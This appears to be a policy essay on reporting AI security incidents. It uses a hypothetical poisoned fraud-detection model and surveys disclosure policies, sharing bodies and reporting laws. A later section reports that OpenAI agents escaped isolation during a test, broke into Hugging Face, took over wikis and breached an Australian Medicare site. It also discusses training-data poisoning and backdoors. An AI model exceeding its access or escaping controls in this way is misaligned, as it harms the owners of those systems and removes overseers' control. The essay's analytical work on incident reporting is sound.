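| Harm | Twitter users saw hate speech | How many |
| Security impact | Integrity, then availability once Microsoft withdrew Tay | Nothing important |
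| Could it affect other systems? | – | Depends on which weakness the attackers used |

Outsiders can record most of what happened in public. The missing fields are mainly those needed to tell data poisoning from the misuse of a command. This would be a fairly good record if judged by the number of completed fields, even though it doesn't settle that main question.

The case would best be filed as one incident linked to two possible vulnerabilities, both marked as unconfirmed: a function that repeated users' words and a model that learned from them. This would show the uncertainty, which MITRE's combined account does not.

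Microsoft could easily narrow down how the trolls affected Tay if it still has copies of the model from before the launch and from when it was shut down. If the hashes of the two parameter files match, the trolls did not change the model's parameters, and Microsoft would only need to check whether Tay had saved their phrases elsewhere. If the hashes differ, Microsoft could compare how the two copies answer the same harmless questions.

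## Who reports AI security incidents, to whom, and what is left out

A company that confirms a poisoning attack usually decides for itself whether to tell anyone, because the laws on AI incidents seldom require it to. Suppose a bank with branches in the United States and Germany buys a fraud-detection model from a specialist supplier. Criminals get false examples into the supplier's training data, so the model approves any payment with a certain reference code. The bank loses $3 million before it notices. The supplier fixes the problem by retraining the model without the false examples, and nobody is hurt.

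This would be a confirmed incident under the three-part test. Every other bank that uses the model would want to know about it, but whether they found out would depend on whom the first bank told.

### Telling the supplier

The bank would probably phone its supplier. An outside security researcher who noticed the problem would have to look for the supplier's disclosure policy, which explains how to report a weakness and sometimes offers a reward (a bug bounty). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no public channel for such reports and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Model providers did best, with about half mentioning AI. Among sellers of data-science and machine-learning platforms, which customers use to build their own models, 68% had no public channel.

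The policies listed data poisoning as in scope six times and out of scope once, so the companies that address poisoning mostly want reports of it. But the six mentions came from at most six companies, or 2.3% of the sample. Most of the others had no policy on poisoning. The researchers collected these policies by August 2025, when companies were updating them quickly, so the share may be higher now.

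A researcher may also have trouble meeting the standard of evidence. Eight companies excluded AI flaws without a demonstrable impact, and five excluded those that a tester couldn't reproduce. Someone who finds 250 suspicious web pages can't show that the pages changed a model unless they have access to its training data. The bank could offer stronger evidence, because it has a list of fraudulent payments that its model approved.

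Even a successful report may reach only the supplier. Disclosure policies mainly cover weaknesses that need fixing, and the company that receives a report usually decides whether to warn its other customers. In this case that company is the supplier, which has an obvious reason not to warn them.

### Sharing in confidence

The bank could instead tell other organisations without telling the public. MITRE started its AI Incident Sharing initiative for this purpose in October 2024, with more than 15 partners, including the banks Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group, whose members receive anonymised data about incidents elsewhere. IT Brew (2024) describes this as an exchange of information for membership, which gives companies some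 reason to contribute.

Anonymising a report of a poisoning case can remove its most useful part. If a bank reports a poisoned fraud model without naming the supplier, other banks won't know to check their own models. If the report names the supplier, and the supplier has only four customers, the other three can probably guess which bank lost money. One compromise would be to circulate hashes of the affected model files. Banks that had the files could check for a match, and anyone else would learn little. This wouldn't work if the supplier ran the model on its own servers.

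MITRE (2025) planned to share anonymised information about attacks and failures, and to add findings from real-world observations to its public ATLAS collection. Anyone can read the ATLAS case studies, but only members receive the shared data, so the public can't tell how many submissions, if any, concerned poisoning.

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is an industry body whose members warn one another about attacks, such as FS-ISAC for banks. The plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called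 the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

A separate organisation had already taken the same name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* advertises the organisation's launch webinar in October 2025.

*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using existing centres. That makes sense for the bank, since FS-ISAC could reach many of the other likely victims. It would work less well if the supplier also sold its model to online shops and insurers, which may belong to other centres or none.

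An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary clearinghouse for AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities (Federal Register, 2026). Reuters reported the launch in July, and its account also concerns flaws that AI systems find in other software (*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, Claims Journal, 2026). Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown but the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. A poisoned fraud model doesn't fit the clearinghouse's task well, because the software around it may have no flaw.

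In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it. That is odd, because CISA already has a voluntary process for problems like the bank's. Its January 2025 guidance covers both incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems and explains what the agency does with reports (CISA, 2025). The bank can therefore send its report to several places, but it isn't required to use any of them, and none has the main job of collecting poisoning cases.

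### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act imposes two separate duties to report a "serious incident". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A large financial loss might count as harm to property, even if no one is injured.

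Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the largest models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice on how to comply sets specific deadlines. Under its ninth commitment, a developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to property. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these reports go to the authorities and not to the public.

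Article 73 applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan. They normally have 15 days to report to a national authority, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. A company that made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it reports to the AI Office instead, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain.

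Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so it is doubtful how much Article 73 can achieve before those dates.

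The delay makes no difference to the bank. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness but explicitly excludes those that detect financial fraud, so the supplier would have no duty under Article 73 even in 2028. A specialised fraud model is also not a general-purpose model. But if the supplier had adapted a very large language model and the poison came from that model's original training data, the model's developer might have to report under Article 55.

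California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
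- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names.

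New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows California's approach but gives large developers only 72 hours to report to the state. Neither law would cover the bank's case, because the supplier is too small and $3 million is far below $1 billion.

General rules on cyber incidents are more promising. A 2022 US law, CIRCIA, will require companies in critical infrastructure, including banking, to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The requirement starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and in 2025 CISA delayed that rule until at least May 2026. The law can cover a serious loss of a system's integrity, so a poisoned model might qualify.

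US banks also have 36 hours to tell their regulator about a computer-security incident that materially disrupts their business. A $3 million loss probably wouldn't disrupt a large bank that much. But the same rule requires a bank's service provider to notify each affected bank if an incident materially degrades its service for four hours or more. If a regulator accepted that approving fraudulent payments counts as degraded service, the provider would have to warn its other customers. Of the rules covered here, only this one would directly require such a warning.

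In Germany, the bank would come under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers "major" IT incidents. Losses above €100,000 are one criterion for a major incident, but they are not enough alone.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Public? | The bank's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | No | Not covered |
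| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | No | Not covered: fraud detection is exempt |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Annual summary only | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | 72 hours | No | Not covered |
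| US, CIRCIA, once its rule applies | Companies in critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | No | Possibly, by the bank |
| US banking rule | Banks and their service providers | Material disruption; for providers, at least four hours of degraded service | 36 hours for banks; as soon as possible for providers | No | Possibly, by the supplier |
| EU, DORA | Banks and other financial firms | Major IT incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | No | Possibly, by the bank |

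The bank is therefore most likely to have to report under rules about banks and computers, rather than rules about AI. A regulator might file the report as an IT failure or a fraud, and nobody searching for AI incidents would find it. Bieringer and colleagues expect mandatory reporting to change databases that now depend on the press. But confidential reports to regulators will not reach those databases unless somebody publishes them in some form.

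An unused backdoor is even easier to leave out. Suppose a frontier developer finds one in its deployed chatbot and traces it to poisoned data. This would be one of the most informative cases anyone could report, but the developer would probably have no duty to report it in California or New York, because no one has died and no money is missing. It might have to report it in Europe if the AI Office regarded the backdoor as a serious cybersecurity breach.

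### What OpenAI chose to disclose

OpenAI's record in 2026 is the best recent evidence of how a large developer reports incidents when it has a lot of discretion. The incidents involved AI agents that exceeded their instructions. As far as is known, nobody had poisoned the agents, so the cases are evidence about reporting, not about how common poisoning is.

OpenAI's own models were responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models were taking part in an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards and got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI disclosed this incident but kept quiet about another, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside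 researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published a report on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying it decided against disclosure because the behaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared" before. Engadget also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known for weeks and stayed silent while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. The Next Web accepts part of OpenAI's explanation, since the Hugging Face break-in had security consequences for another company, while the wiki posts looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But this distinction left OpenAI to decide how to classify each incident.

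Fortune (2026) reports that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them said the company refused to answer. It adds that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California's law was already in force, but posts on a wiki would probably not have met any of its four triggers. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had reported the posts before or after the researchers exposed them.

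Within days, researchers traced the agents to more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to a later article by Fortune (2026). OpenAI then introduced a disclosure framework and published six incidents under it. It also set up a new internal process for raising safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Four more disclosures followed in October. OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

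The breach of an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, is documented in much more detail. Williams (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of messages that the government gave to parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the site on 19 June and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

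| Period | Days | What caused the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team had not yet documented the breach; it did so after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had documented the breach but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tips from the public; officials had to notice the email, confirm the weakness and tell the prime minister's office |

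The process took 92 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He had good reason to complain about the 29 days between OpenAI learning of the breach and Australia hearing about it, but a legal deadline that started when OpenAI knew would have shortened only that period. With a five-day deadline starting on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 17 August, 24 days earlier. The 54 days before 12 August would have been the same. An email to the right person might have saved most of a week.

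These cases were relatively easy to discover. The wiki kept a public edit history, from which outsiders could rebuild deleted pages, and the Medicare site had an owner who could check its logs. A poisoned training set normally has neither, so a developer that stayed silent about one would be much less likely to be found out. I expect voluntary reports of poisoning to be slower and rarer than reports of these cases.

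Voluntary reporting also makes candid companies look worse than quiet ones. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company chose to publish, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's or that other companies' agents never do. Companies that took part in an assessment in early 2026 anonymously shared only two more incidents.

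### Should reporting be compulsory?

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that the company with the information pays the cost of reporting while others get most of the benefit. Suppose the supplier of the fraud model would lose $1 million in legal fees and cancelled contracts by reporting, and the warning would save ten other banks $500,000 each. Reporting would save $4 million overall, but a supplier that considers only its own finances will stay silent. If every supplier has to report, those that report honestly are also at less of a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI itself now calls for common transparency rules for developers of frontier models.

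Companies usually object that a report can be used against them. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health industry's information-sharing centre, said the government must deal with the legal risks that stop companies from discussing incidents. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new federal council lacks the liability protections of the one it replaced.

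Lawmakers can reduce this risk. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) lists the protections that a 2015 law gives to companies that share threat information voluntarily. The government can't use the information in regulatory enforcement or release it under freedom-of-information law, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege. But Congress let that law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025, which gives a cautious lawyer less reason to rely on it. Such protection should cover only the report, so that the bank can still sue over the $3 million if the supplier ignored obvious signs of poisoning.

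A report might also help attackers. If it described the reference code, other criminals could use the backdoor at any bank that still had the old model. The danger could last longer than with an ordinary software flaw, because retraining a large model can take much longer than correcting a line of code. This is a good reason to delay publication and leave out the trigger, but a weak one for not telling the regulator or the other banks, which can't protect themselves otherwise. The regulator would need to guard its files well, because a collection of unfixed backdoors would attract attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues' experts raised the possibility of attacks on the reporting system itself.

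Privacy is usually easier to deal with. The poisoned examples may be records of real people's payments, and European data-protection law applies to incident reports too. But the regulator rarely needs the records at the start, so the supplier can keep them and report only how many there were and where they came from.

False reports are a more serious problem for poisoning than for most attacks because the evidence is often ambiguous. A rival could accuse a supplier of selling a backdoored model, and the supplier might need weeks to disprove it. California accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, so its officials will have to sort the plausible ones from the rest. Honest companies could also flood the system if a law required a report every time a scanner flagged a model, since most of those reports would be false alarms. But a law that required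 reports only after proof would let companies avoid reporting by never finishing an investigation.

A two-stage reporting duty would be a reasonable compromise. The supplier would send a short confidential notice once it had good reason to suspect poisoning, and later report what its investigation found. The regulator could then publish confirmed cases without names and withdraw the mistaken ones.

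The hardest objection to answer is that reporting deadlines penalize companies that look for incidents. Under most of these laws, the deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, so a developer that never checks its training data never has to report anything. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old runs, and a prime minister then publicly criticized the company. A duty to report would therefore work much better if companies also had to keep training records and examine them after a credible warning. That would cost more and would be excessive for a small company with a harmless product, but it is easier to justify for a supplier whose model decides which payments a bank will approve.
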